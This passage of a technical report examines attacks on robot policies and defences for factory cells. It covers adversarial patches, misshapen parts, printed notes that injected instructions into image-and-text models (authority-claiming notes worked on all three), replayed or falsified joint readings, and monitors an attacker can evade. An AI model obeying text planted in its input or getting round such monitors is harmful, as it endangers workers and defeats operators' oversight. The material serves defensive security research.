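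An outsider often won't know which model a plant uses. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a patch using one model, FastWAM, and tried it unchanged on four others. Each model used a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, and the patch lay under the object the robot had to pick up. Each entry in the table is the average success over 400 simulated runs.

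| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |

A second version of the patch did about as well. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot, but they put the figures in a supplement.

Other patches transfer less well. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes one designed to work across different VLAs. When Han and colleagues tried it on π0-FAST, a relative of π0, the robot failed 26% of the time, compared with 21% with a harmless picture and 14.5% with neither. The same method worked better for Liu and colleagues, but their own patch was more effective on all four models. Han and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have set it up as carefully as their own. This is less of a concern with Liu and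 colleagues, because two of them, Hui Lu and Yi Yu, also worked on the earlier patch.

### Parts that slip

An attacker can also make a robot fail without misleading its vision. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the shape of objects so that a grip that used to hold them no longer did. This would also work on a programmed arm.

A two-fingered gripper holds a part by friction. In their simulation each finger could carry 0.6 times the force with which it pressed, so holding a 1 kg part (9.8 newtons) takes at least

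*F* = 9.8 / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 8.2 newtons per finger.

That is enough only if the part hangs evenly. If its centre of gravity lies to one side of the fingers, the part also tends to twist, and the fingers have to press harder. The altered shapes keep the part's weight the same but shift its centre of gravity and tilt the surfaces the fingers touch. A model strawberry that originally needed 8.3 newtons, almost the minimum, needed 33.2 after the change.

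The alteration to the strawberry was one of the most effective. Across the 20 objects in the benchmark, the average force a two-fingered gripper needed rose from 19.8 to 26.1 newtons, though six objects became easier to lift. The team also 3D-printed two of the objects in their original and altered shapes and filled them with lead so that each weighed 1 kg. A real gripper lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions.

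The attacker has to know in advance where the gripper will take hold, and the researchers used the same grip for the original and altered shapes. A policy that looks at the part might grip the altered version somewhere else. The attack therefore suits a plant that handles the same part the same way all day, if the attacker can get misshapen parts into the supply. A firmer grip would often defeat the attack, since none of the altered objects needed more than 44 newtons from the two-fingered gripper, but fragile parts may not withstand the extra force.

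### Steering the arm

Han and colleagues designed a patch that looks like an ordinary picture but is meant to make a robot perform a chosen movement. They tested a printed copy on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the patch into view, carried on when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. In other runs, the patch made the arm move forward when it should not have.

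This attack steers the robot, but only to a single simple action, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs on the real arm. Its headline rates (between 79% and 100% in simulation, depending on the model and on how much the attacker knew) measure how often tasks failed, not how often the robot made the chosen movement. When the attacker could see only the model's output, designing one patch took about 205,000 queries. The attacker couldn't send that many to a plant's own robot unnoticed, so they would need a copy of the model.

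In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the same patch under the second object. The robot completed only 10 of 300 runs, but in 253 of the 290 failures it had handled the first object correctly. In the screw cell, an attacker might likewise spoil the handling of one kind of screw and leave the other alone. That could look like a fault in the parts, which is worse for the plant than an arm that has obviously stopped working. The attack still doesn't make the robot do a different job.

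The strongest steering results come from an attacker with more access. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone can alter the camera images in the camera, in the computer's memory or on the way to a remote server. That is closer to a break-in than to leaving an object on a table. The attacker can also change the pattern from frame to frame, which isn't possible with a printed patch, and so guide the arm along a path.

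Huang and colleagues argue that a robot which merely fails its task has not necessarily done anything unsafe. They graded outcomes using ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people:

- A critical violation brings a hazardous tool too close to a person, so that the distance between tool and person falls below a set threshold.
- A dangerous violation moves the arm or an object faster than its limit, or releases an object too early.
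- A risky violation makes the robot touch something it should not.

The researchers attacked two learned policies, ACT and Baku, in nine simulated scenes. Averaged over both policies, the attack caused critical violations in 72% of runs, dangerous ones in 52% and risky ones in 50%, according to the paper's table of results. The introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%, so at least one set is wrong. The attack also depended heavily on knowing the model. When the researchers designed it on a substitute for ACT, success fell from 50% to 10%.

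In a physical test, a Universal Robots UR3 arm holding a knife was tasked with cutting an apple. In four of ten trials, it turned towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers had prepared the altered movement sequences beforehand and replayed them on the arm, so the test shows what such movements can lead to, but not that the attack works live. They don't report whether the arm's own safety functions would have intervened. Limits on speed and force would help less than usual, because a knife can cut even when it moves slowly and with little force.

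### Altered commands and text in the scene

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two ways of misleading a robot with words. An attacker can change the instruction before the robot receives it, or place text in view of the robot's camera.

Changing the instruction takes access to the microphone, the operator's screen or the software that passes the order on. According to Han and colleagues, a 2025 study by Eliot Jones and others showed that hostile instructions can derail a robot, and a 2026 attack called SABER does so with limited edits and no knowledge of the model's internals. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) go further in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, writing that the 2025 study gained complete control over VLA-driven robots. A robot may fail even without a clever edit, since a single unfamiliar word was enough to worsen the untampered model's performance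 in Bühler and Schutera's trials.

An attacker can place text in the scene without any access to the system, and the results show that such text can steer a model into planning the action the attacker wants. Samarakoon and colleagues set out fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note on the table. They gave photographs of the scene to three general image-and-text models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B) and asked each to plan the robot's next move. They counted an attack as successful only if the plan matched what the note's author wanted, such as putting fruit in the wrong basket. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini and 5.0% with Qwen. Notes that claimed some official authority worked on all three models.

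Gemini followed the note more often when the operator's order spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2% of trials) than when it only named the basket (21.3%). In 99.9% of the successful attacks the model's written explanation mentioned the note, so the models had taken it as an instruction rather than misread the scene. When Gemini resisted, it usually rejected the note explicitly, whereas GPT-4o often seemed not to notice it, a form of resistance that might weaken in a model with better vision.

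The study tested three older models and did not move a robot arm. Its 5,670 trials are ten repeats each of 567 set-ups, and a model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question again, so the trials provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, put stickers bearing an object's name around a simulated home, and a household robot mistook other things for that object. The attack worked in 40 of 59 usable runs (67.8%), and the robot often picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The robot stored the mistake in its map of the room, so the mistake outlasted the sticker. The robot's original object detector does not respond to printed words in this way, so the researchers added CLIP, a recognition model that does, to represent the many robots that rely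 on such models. The choice of recognition software is therefore part of a factory's defence, and a cell that identifies screws by colour and size has little reason to use a model that responds to printed words.

### How much of this carries over to a factory

Most differences between a factory cell and these test scenes help the owner. The camera and lamps stay fixed and the background hardly changes, so software can compare each image with a reference picture and flag a new 18 cm square. Few people come near a fenced cell. The parts are known, and a plant that measures incoming parts would catch many of the misshapen ones. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch from under the object to other spots on the table, task success recovered to between 50% and 91%, depending on the spot and the model. Keeping the area around the parts clear and cropping the rest out of the image should therefore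 remove much of the risk.

Some of these advantages also help an attacker. With a fixed camera and constant light, the pattern has to work from only one angle and in one light. With few people around, there are few visitors but also few witnesses, and a printed carton from a supplier can enter the cell without anyone walking in. The attacker does not always have to guess the model either. The Erlangen cell used Pi0.5, a later model from the company that made π0, the model that lost the most in the table above. Retraining on a factory's own recordings changes a model, but the models in that table had also been retrained on LIBERO tasks, and the patch still worked.

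Factories also have less room for error than laboratories. In the table, a random pattern not designed by an attacker cut success by 7 to 17 points. A cell that has to get nearly every part right could lose a shift's output because of a new poster or a badly placed box.

The gripper attack that Li and colleagues repeated lost most of its effect between simulation and a real arm, but the printed patch on the ROKAE arm lost little or none. A likely reason is that the patch only had to cause failure, which is easier on a real arm that already fails 28% to 42% of the time. None of these studies tested a patch on an arm that works reliably at a factory job, which is the case that matters most here.

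### Defences

Liu and colleagues' patch worked against policies that used two camera views. They did not compare one camera with two, so their results don't show how much the second one helped. A second camera can't help much if both cameras see the patch, as they did when the patch lay under the object. A camera that sees the parts but not the table surface might do better.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each image before it reached the model, but this lowered the failure rate only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.2% and 80.2% respectively. Huang and colleagues list training on attacked images among the standard defences but did not try it against their own attack. A plant could cheaply add harmless prints and stray objects to its demonstrations. This should reduce the losses that random patterns cause, although it may not help against a pattern designed afterwards.

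**Keeping orders apart from scene text** has the best test results. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three measures against all 20 of their notes. Telling the model to disregard instructions in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, a two-stage verification was 85% to 100% effective, and blanking out all text in the image before the model saw it was 100% effective. Blanking suits a cell that never needs to read, but many cells do, for example to sort cartons by label, and it would also hide real warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes software that tries to distinguish text the robot should heed from text it should ignore. With this software, a small JetCobot arm heeded a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet, and ignored words in a picture that had made an unprotected robot refuse its task. These two demonstrations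 don't establish a success rate.

**Fixed task lists.** A factory robot has few jobs, so its operator can choose from a stored list instead of typing or speaking. This removes most opportunities to alter a command, and software can check that the text reaching the model exactly matches the stored entry. A list gives less protection against text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues' models could already name only a red, green or blue basket, and the notes still got them to pick the wrong one.

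An owner can take the sorting decision away from the model by putting the rule, grey screws left and black ones right, in an ordinary program. The model would then only identify each screw and move it. A note on the table could no longer change the rule, and an inspector could again read the rule in the code and compare it with the approved copy. A patch or label could still make the model mistake a black screw for a grey one or drop it on the way.

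## Checking a robot's movements with an independent camera

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made machines run wrongly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed its code and found two separate attacks. The older one infected the Siemens controllers that protected the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium gas. It placed itself between the controller's program and the signals from the plant and recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop to the screens and any automatic alarms while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues (2013), in *Stuxnet 0.5*, also found the recording step in the code and concluded that the attack was designed to raise the pressure to five times its normal level. Neither analysis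 establishes whether the attack succeeded.

Langner points out that the later attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay recorded data, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored readings stopped updating and stayed at their usual value. Meanwhile the centrifuges sped up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute or, in another phase, slowed almost to a stop. He thinks the staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The malware could not falsify the sound, because the sound did not pass through the controller. A separate camera can provide similar evidence about a robot arm.

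### Replay and false-data attacks

An attacker can hide an arm's real movement by falsifying the joint angles that the controller reports. In a replay attack, the attacker replaces the live readings with readings recorded during normal work. In a false-data attack, the attacker adds a chosen error to the live readings:

reported angle = true angle + error

A monitor that receives only the controller's readings can't detect a good replay, because the readings come from a real, normal cycle. It could check for random noise that repeats exactly, as the noise would in a 21-second loop, but an attacker with many recorded cycles doesn't have to repeat any of them.

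False joint readings are hard to detect because the controller uses them to position the arm. An error of 0.2 degrees in a reading has the same effect as altered calibration: the joint ends up 0.2 degrees off while its reading appears correct. A monitor can instead predict each reading from the previous one and the motor command, and raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. But it can detect the error only when it first appears, because a joint that is 0.2 degrees off responds to its motor almost exactly as a correctly placed one does, so later readings match the predictions. *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2026) shows with a simulated six-joint arm that an attacker who knows the whole system can build up the error while staying below the alarm threshold.

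In *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, Ueda and Blevins (2024) got a similar result on a real six-jointed FANUC arm. They falsified data on its communication line so that the arm traced a rescaled, mirrored or slanted version of its path. The error visible to the system's users was about the same as in a normal run. To make a mirrored path look normal, the attacker has to alter both the commands going to the arm and the readings coming back, so that the two changes cancel out.

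### From camera image to alarm

In *ViSTR-GP* (2025), Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues compare the reported joint angles with the view from a camera that the robot controller neither commands nor reads. The camera hangs above the cell and films the arm at 30 frames a second. A person marks the arm by clicking on it a few times in one frame, and software follows it through the later frames. The software reduces each frame to the arm's silhouette, which removes most of the effect of changes in lighting and background.

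The software estimates each joint's angle from the silhouette. It gives a weight to every row and every column of the picture and computes

angle = sum over all pixels of (row weight × pixel value × column weight)

Each joint has its own row weights, but all six joints share the column weights. For a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high, that makes 6 × 480 + 640 = 3,520 weights. Giving each pixel its own weight for each joint would take about 1.8 million, far too many to learn from the ten normal cycles the researchers recorded. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates are close to the angles the controller reported in those cycles.

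The check then subtracts the estimated angle from the reported one. The estimates are off by 2.1 degrees on average, or about 16 mm at 45 cm from the joint, so the raw difference would not reveal a 2 mm shift. But the arm repeats the same movement in every cycle, and the estimate tends to be wrong by a similar amount at the same moment in each cycle. The researchers therefore calculate the average difference for each moment and look for departures from it. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at nearby times are related, to predict the next difference and how much it normally varies.

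For a single joint, the alarm score is

score = ((difference − expected difference) / normal variation)²

If the six joints varied independently, the total would be the sum of six such scores. The full formula also allows for errors that rise and fall together. The researchers accepted a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in each frame, which puts the threshold at about 18.5. If every joint departs from its expected difference by 1.8 times the normal variation, the total is 6 × 1.8² ≈ 19.4, and the alarm goes off. A given joint would depart that far in about 7% of normal frames.

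### The test on a Yaskawa arm

The researchers tested the method at the University of South Carolina, in a laboratory with five Yaskawa arms, a conveyor loop and a Siemens PLC. One of the arms assembled and took apart a four-part model rocket in cycles of about 634 frames, or 21 seconds. For the attacks, they altered the job so that the gripper went 5 cm, 1 cm, 5 mm or 2 mm too low, and replaced the reported angles with those from a normal cycle. They repeated each attack three times, with one normal cycle followed by three attacked ones.

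The evaluation compared the full method with three simpler versions. One replaced the row and column weights with a small neural network, another assumed that the differences vary by the same amount at every moment of the cycle, and the third did both.

| Estimate of the angles | Normal variation | Average error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column weights | Changes during the cycle | 2.1° | Most alarms and shortest delay for all four shifts |
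| Row and column weights | Constant | 2.1° | Second best overall |
| Small neural network | Changes during the cycle | 5.0° | Much less sensitive to small shifts |
| Small neural network | Constant | 5.0° | Few alarms and long delays for small shifts |

Aftabi and colleagues show the detection delays only in a bar chart, without numbers, but they write that the full method raised frequent alarms almost immediately, even for shifts of 2 to 5 mm. The comparison shows that both parts of the method help. The team did not test other independent signals, such as the arm's power consumption or sound, which earlier studies have used, so the comparison doesn't show whether a camera is better.

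The speed of the alarms is a little puzzling, because the altered jobs imitated the normal one and differed mainly in where the gripper ended up. An alarm near the start of the cycle may have responded to something else, such as a slight timing difference between the recording and the live movement. The researchers could have tested this by replaying old readings while the arm did its normal job. The clean cycle at the start of each run is a partial control, and in the plotted runs the differences stayed within the normal range until the attack began. However, the researchers set the alarm threshold on the normal cycles used to fit and validate the model, and they don't report a false-alarm rate for new cycles.

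A larger problem for learning robots is that the method relies on repetition. A learned policy that picks up screws wherever they lie moves differently each time, so there is no normal difference for, say, the tenth second of the cycle. Aftabi and colleagues acknowledge that highly varied work may need several cameras or more detailed image features. They tested the method on only one arm doing one task. The camera also has to be recalibrated whenever it is moved.

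The camera also has to stay out of the attacker's reach, which the researchers assume. The computer that compares the two sets of angles needs the controller's readings, so it has some connection to the controller. At Natanz, small, separate pressure controllers ran the exhaust valves but had a data link to the main controller. Langner believes the malware used this link to change their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. A plant can reduce this risk with a link that carries data only from the robot controller to the comparing computer.

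### How many false alarms a plant can bear

A 0.5% chance of a false alarm per frame suits a laboratory comparison, but at 30 frames a second it means nine false alarms a minute. A plant would need a much stricter setting. Suppose a monitor makes 10 checks a second and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. In an eight-hour shift it would raise

10 × 3,600 × 8 × 0.0001 ≈ 29 false alarms.

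If each alarm stopped the arm for five minutes, the plant would lose nearly two and a half hours. Attacks are rare, so almost every alarm would be false, and the staff would soon ignore them or switch the monitor off.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two alarms in a row. With 288,000 checks per shift and a false-alarm probability of 0.0001 per check, the expected number would fall to 288,000 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.003 per shift, or about one in 350 shifts, if the checks were independent. But neighbouring video frames are very similar, so whatever caused one false alarm is often still there at the next check. If half of the false alarms lasted into the next check, about 14 per shift would remain. A plant therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own line.

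Another method is to add up the scores from several checks, as Gualandi and Papadopoulos do. A score based on six joints averages 6 in normal work, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If an attack raises the average by 4, the increase in a single check is only 1.2 standard deviations and is easily mistaken for noise. Over ten checks, the normal total averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 11, and the attack adds 40, or 3.7 standard deviations. At 10 checks a second, adding up ten scores delays detection by up to a second.

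A rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total instead:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − allowance)

With an allowance of 8, the total usually falls back towards zero when scores are normal. If an attack raises the average score to 10, the total grows by about 2 per check, so an alarm set at 40 would go off after roughly 20 checks, or two seconds. Aftabi and colleagues did not use a cumulative rule, but they expect that one would shorten their delays.

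A plant can also make false alarms less disruptive by slowing the arm as suspicion grows, so that a brief false alarm reduces its speed only a little. Gualandi and Papadopoulos's software calculates where the arm should be from the commands alone and compares this with the estimate based on the sensors. The further apart the two are, the more it scales down the commanded acceleration. The owner can set it so that, for example, the arm still gets at least 90% of the original commanded acceleration in 99% of normal checks. In simulation, this considerably reduced how far an attacker could push the arm off course. The defence assumes that the attacker can alter the sensor readings but not the control software, so it would not have stopped the researchers who took over the ABB controller.

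### Safety filters

The camera check does not flag a dangerous movement if the controller reports it accurately. If a misled policy swings the arm towards a fence, for example, the camera images still match the reported angles. A safety filter handles this case because it checks each command before the arm carries it out.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, written *h*, which measures the safety margin. In the simplest case, *h* is the distance from the arm to the fence. The filter allows a movement only if

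rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Suppose the arm is 0.20 m from the fence and α is 2 per second. The distance may then shrink by at most 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 metres per second. At 0.10 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.05 m it is 0.1 m/s. An arm that always approaches at the highest permitted speed is 0.20 × e^(−2*t*) metres from the fence after *t* seconds. That leaves 2.7 cm after one second, and in theory the arm never touches the fence.

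The constant α must be small enough for the arm's brakes to follow this curve, which requires slowing down at a rate of α² × *h*, or 0.8 m/s² at the start of the example. With α at 10 per second, the arm could approach at 2 m/s from the same distance but would have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, which a heavily loaded arm may not manage.

When a policy commands a forbidden movement, the filter normally substitutes the nearest permitted one. For example, if the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the fence and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the fence to 0.4 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

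However, the filter needs an accurate margin. If false data make the arm seem 0.10 m further from the fence than it is, the filter will allow 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s and could let the arm travel 10 cm past the line. An independent camera can expose such false readings, so it also protects the filter. Keeping the arm away from people is harder than keeping it away from a fence, because *h* also falls when a worker walks towards the arm, and the filter needs reliable sensors to detect this. A filter that runs on the robot controller cannot protect against someone who has taken over that controller.

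### Checking the work itself

Neither check tests whether the arm is doing the right job. The table shows how they would respond to three problems in the screw cell.

| Problem | Camera check | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| The arm works 1 cm too low while the controller replays normal readings | Raises an alarm | Does nothing unless the arm nears a limit |
| A misled policy swings the arm at the fence, and the readings are true | Stays silent | Slows or blocks the movement |
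| The arm smoothly puts black screws into the grey container, and the readings are true | Stays silent | Does nothing |

For a programmed robot, comparing the reported path with the approved path fills much of this gap. If the two match and the camera confirms the report, the arm has followed the approved path. A learned policy has no single approved path, so the monitor has to look at how the task is going.

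*RoboMonitor* (2026) uses the written instruction and camera images to identify the current phase of the task, detect failures and recognise when the task is complete. Its developers first trained it on 25 hours of robot recordings covering 12 tasks, so that it needed fewer hand-labelled examples. A robot system that used the monitor completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting trials and 35 of 40 real reel-packing trials, and the monitor did not trigger any unnecessary recoveries. Forty trials are too few to show that false triggers would be rare in a factory. If the true rate were one in 25, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no false triggers in 40 trials, and a line that packed one reel a minute would have about 19 per eight-hour shift.

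A faster approach uses the policy's own internal signals. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) estimates how far a task has progressed from signals inside Pi0.5, the model used at Erlangen, and treats a lack of progress as a sign of failure. It needs only successful demonstrations for training and runs between 5 and 20,000 times faster than a monitor based on a separate large model. On six real tasks it had an AUROC of 0.78, which means it rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its security weakness is that the signals come from the policy being checked. If a pattern on the table makes the policy mistake a black screw for a grey one, its internal signals may show normal progress while it fills the wrong container.

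A separate model avoids this dependence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 work on monitoring, describes a general image-and-text model that compares video of the robot with a written task description and a time limit. The description has to be detailed enough to leave no doubt about what counts as finished. But such a model may also read any text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues found in tests that printed notes misled models of this kind, so one note might mislead both the policy and its monitor.

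In many factory cells, a simple sensor could do some of the camera's checking. A colour sensor at the mouth of each container in the screw cell, wired to its own alarm, would detect a black screw entering the grey container. It would not detect screws that never arrive, such as those that the tampered FANUC and xArm policies dropped, so the cell would also need a way to count or weigh the screws that reach each container.

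## What the robot safety standard ISO 10218:2025 requires

The industry's agreed minimum for robot safety is ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the February 2025 edition with the 2011 edition and found that only the newer one covers cybersecurity. A maker could therefore follow the 2011 edition closely and still sell an arm that took orders from any computer on its network.

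### Who has to follow it

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of the standard, is for companies that make robots. It treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine because the arm can't do a job until someone adds a gripper, a program and a workplace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 2, is for the integrators who build the finished cell. The division matters for security because the maker decides which network services an arm offers and the integrator decides what to connect to it.

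Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, adds that many plants buy equipment and assemble it themselves, and may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. She led the working group that wrote the new edition and works for Universal Robots. By her reasoning, a plant that adds a learned policy to an arm it already owns is probably doing an integrator's work and should meet the requirements for integrators.

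Part 1 does not cover most robots now in factories, because ISO does not apply it to robots made before its publication. Based on IFR's figures, nearly nine in ten of the robots operating in 2025 were installed before that year. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition to remain valid until about spring 2027.

An ISO standard is voluntary until a law, a customer or a national body adopts it. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts in a single document, according to Intertek's *ISO 10218 Update*. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) also mentions a Canadian version, Z434. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. That listing has legal effects for manufacturers.

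### The cybersecurity clauses

Engineers have long designed safety functions to meet reliability targets, and these targets show why security needed a clause of its own. For most robots, the new edition accepts a safety function without a duplicate channel if it fails dangerously less than 0.000000443 times an hour, a limit that KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) described before publication. Over a year of continuous running, that comes to

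8,760 hours × 0.000000443 ≈ 0.0039 dangerous failures,

or one in about 258 years. The figure is for faults in the equipment. An intruder who can edit the speed limit needs only one attempt, however reliable the hardware is.

Both parts now require the maker or integrator to carry out a cyber threat assessment, which covers how someone could attack the robot and what the consequences would be. If the assessment finds that a threat could lead to a risk, they must take measures against it. Hartmann and colleagues list secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encrypted protocols as measures for makers. Integrators must protect the control system against unauthorised access.

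It is unclear which risks the condition covers, but it more likely concerns risks of injury than security risks in general. In the foreword to Part 1, ISO says it added cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Hartmann and colleagues write "security risk", but nearly every threat is a security risk, so on that reading the condition would exclude almost nothing.

On this account, the clause requires an assessment rather than a fixed level of protection, so two makers could reach different conclusions about similar arms. A network service that can release an arm's brakes would surely count as a safety risk, but a maker might still argue, as Universal Robots did for years, that a protected network is enough protection. KEBA, which sells control systems to robot makers, expects that small and medium-sized makers won't manage continuous security maintenance and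 will turn to outside suppliers. If KEBA is right, a flaw in one supplier's product could end up in several brands of robot.

The handbook must also cover security. The maker must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the organisational measures that users need. The integrator must do the same for the cell, including firewalls, recovery plans and the updates that the user must install. This would help the plants in the Milan survey that enforced no access rules. But a handbook describes the cell as delivered, so owners could not have learned from it in March 2026 that their version of PolyScope 5 had a newly repaired flaw.

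The edition also has new rules for the settings of safety functions, such as the maximum speed. Makers have to generate a checksum, a short number calculated from the settings, so that users can verify them. A 32-bit checksum would miss only about one in 4.3 billion random changes, but an intruder who changes a setting can calculate a matching checksum. This makes Part 2's requirement for protection against unauthorised changes important. These rules would not cover the servo gain that the Milan researchers halved on the ABB robot, because it is an ordinary control setting.

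The rules on communication protect safety signals, such as a stop request from a PLC, against corruption, delay and masking, in which one message is mistaken for another. A committee member explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the committee concentrated on the "black channel" approach, where designers assume that the network is unreliable and put the checks in the devices at each end. This protection does not cover a learned policy's movement commands, because they are ordinary traffic.

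### Who may command the robot

Single point of control means that only one source at a time can start the arm or take control of it. When an operator is steering from the pendant, a command from any other computer must have no effect. ISO lists single point of control among the safety functions in Part 1, alongside speed monitoring. Universal Robots' safety notice of March 2026 described the failure this rule is meant to prevent, in which some services kept accepting remote commands while the pendant was in use.

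Part 2 deals separately with local control, at the cell, and remote control, for example over a network. Hartmann and colleagues report that it sets conditions for switching on remote control and gives priority to local control. In the screw cell, a technician at the maker's office should not be able to take control of the arm from the worker standing beside it. Wireless pendants must be paired with a specific robot so that the operator doesn't move the wrong one.

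The operating mode determines which of these sources controls the robot. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that staff can lock in each position, such as a switch with a removable key. The maker may instead restrict access another way, such as with a code. The two may be equivalent for safety, but an intruder on the network can steal a code and can't turn a key. However, if the controller's software reads the switch, someone who has taken over that software may be able to make it ignore the switch.

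These rules specify who may command the robot, but not whether the commands are right. In automatic mode, the authorised source is the computer that runs the learned policy, so anyone who takes over that computer gains its authority. Misleading a VLA with a printed note does not break the rules either, because the resulting command still comes from the authorised computer.

### From robot safety to network zones

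The committee member writes that, for the threat assessment, ISO 10218 points to IEC TS 63074:2023, which in turn relies on IEC 62443. Both come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC TS 63074 covers attacks that could weaken a machine's safety functions, and IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems in general. He would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443, which suggests that a maker can meet ISO 10218 without meeting all of IEC 62443.

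Under IEC 62443, the owner divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and decides what may pass through each connection between zones, called a conduit. The requirements for each zone fall into seven groups, which the table applies to the learned policy's computer in the screw cell.

| Group of requirements | Example for the policy's computer |
|---|---|
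| Identification and authentication | People and programs must log in before they can use it |
| Use control | An operator can start a job but can't load a new model |
| System integrity | It runs only software and model files that match signed copies |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders can't read the recordings of the job |
| Restricted data flow | It exchanges data only with the robot controller and the model store |
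| Timely response to events | It logs every change, and somebody reads the log |
| Resource availability | Staff can quickly restore it from a backup |

The owner then chooses a security level for each zone according to the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills, and level 3 one with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 adds extensive resources and strong motivation, as Stuxnet's makers had. The owner can also set different levels for the seven groups within one zone, such as a high level for integrity and a lower one for confidentiality in a robot cell.

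### Zones for the screw cell

The computer that runs the policy should have its own zone. It runs far more software than the robot controller, including camera drivers and perhaps ROS 2, and the plant will want to update its model often. Each program and update gives an attacker another way in. If the computer shared a zone with the controller, an intruder who got into one could easily reach the other.

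The conduit between them should carry movement commands one way and joint readings the other, and block everything else. An intruder could relay other commands through the policy's computer, so the conduit has to check the type of command as well as the sender.

The levels below are judgements for this example, not values from the standard.

| Zone | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller, emergency stop and speed limits | 3 | Tampering could injure someone, and strict rules cost little because the zone needs few connections |
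| Robot controller, pendant and PLC | 3 | An intruder here can move the arm and falsify its readings |
| Policy's computer and its cameras | 2, with 3 for integrity | The limits in other zones contain a wrong movement, but an altered model is hard to notice |
| Independent camera and its computer | 3 | The check is worthless if whoever controls the arm can also silence the alarm |
| Model store and training recordings | 2, with 3 for integrity | One altered file reaches every cell that loads it |
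| Office network and remote maintenance | 2 | Many people use it, so the other zones should treat its traffic as untrusted |

Level 3 attackers differ from level 2 attackers partly in their knowledge of industrial systems, but Booz Allen's agents got into industrial devices without advanced guidance on such systems. If AI can supply that knowledge, even a small plant, which might find so much level 3 protection excessive, has to expect attackers with level 3 skills and level 2 resources.

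Zones don't stop an attack that arrives by a permitted route. For example, a poisoned model from a trusted supplier passes through the conduit with a valid signature. IEC 62443 also requires input checks, but a photograph of a misleading carton is a valid image. In these cases, zones only limit what the misled policy can reach.

### Safe work and intended work

ISO 10218 deals with hazards. For risk assessment it relies on ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, which defines harm as injury or damage to health. Part 1 covers hazards in intended use and in misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee. According to ANSI, Part 2 has a matching scope, based on what the integrator can foresee.

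An intruder who swaps the two containers in the screw cell's program puts nobody in danger. On the narrower reading, an integrator could therefore record this threat in the assessment and take no measure against it without breaching the standard. This gap is clearest for the new class of very weak robots, which can missort screws just as stronger ones can. Class I arms have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm a second, and their safety functions can meet lower reliability targets.

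Delayed harm is also hard to fit within the standard. ISO describes the purpose of Part 2 as safeguarding operators during work such as programming, operation and repair. A driver injured when a misplaced weld fails two years later was never an operator of the robot cell. A battery inserted backwards is a borderline case, since it might catch fire while the worker is still beside the table.

The gap is narrower in practice than in the wording. An intruder who can swap the containers can usually change the arm's path too. Changing the path is a safety risk, so the login that prevents it also prevents the swap. The gap remains where an attacker can spoil the work but cannot endanger anyone, as with many misleading objects and notes, or training data altered so that the arm gently puts parts in the wrong place. It also remains for an employee authorized to edit the program.

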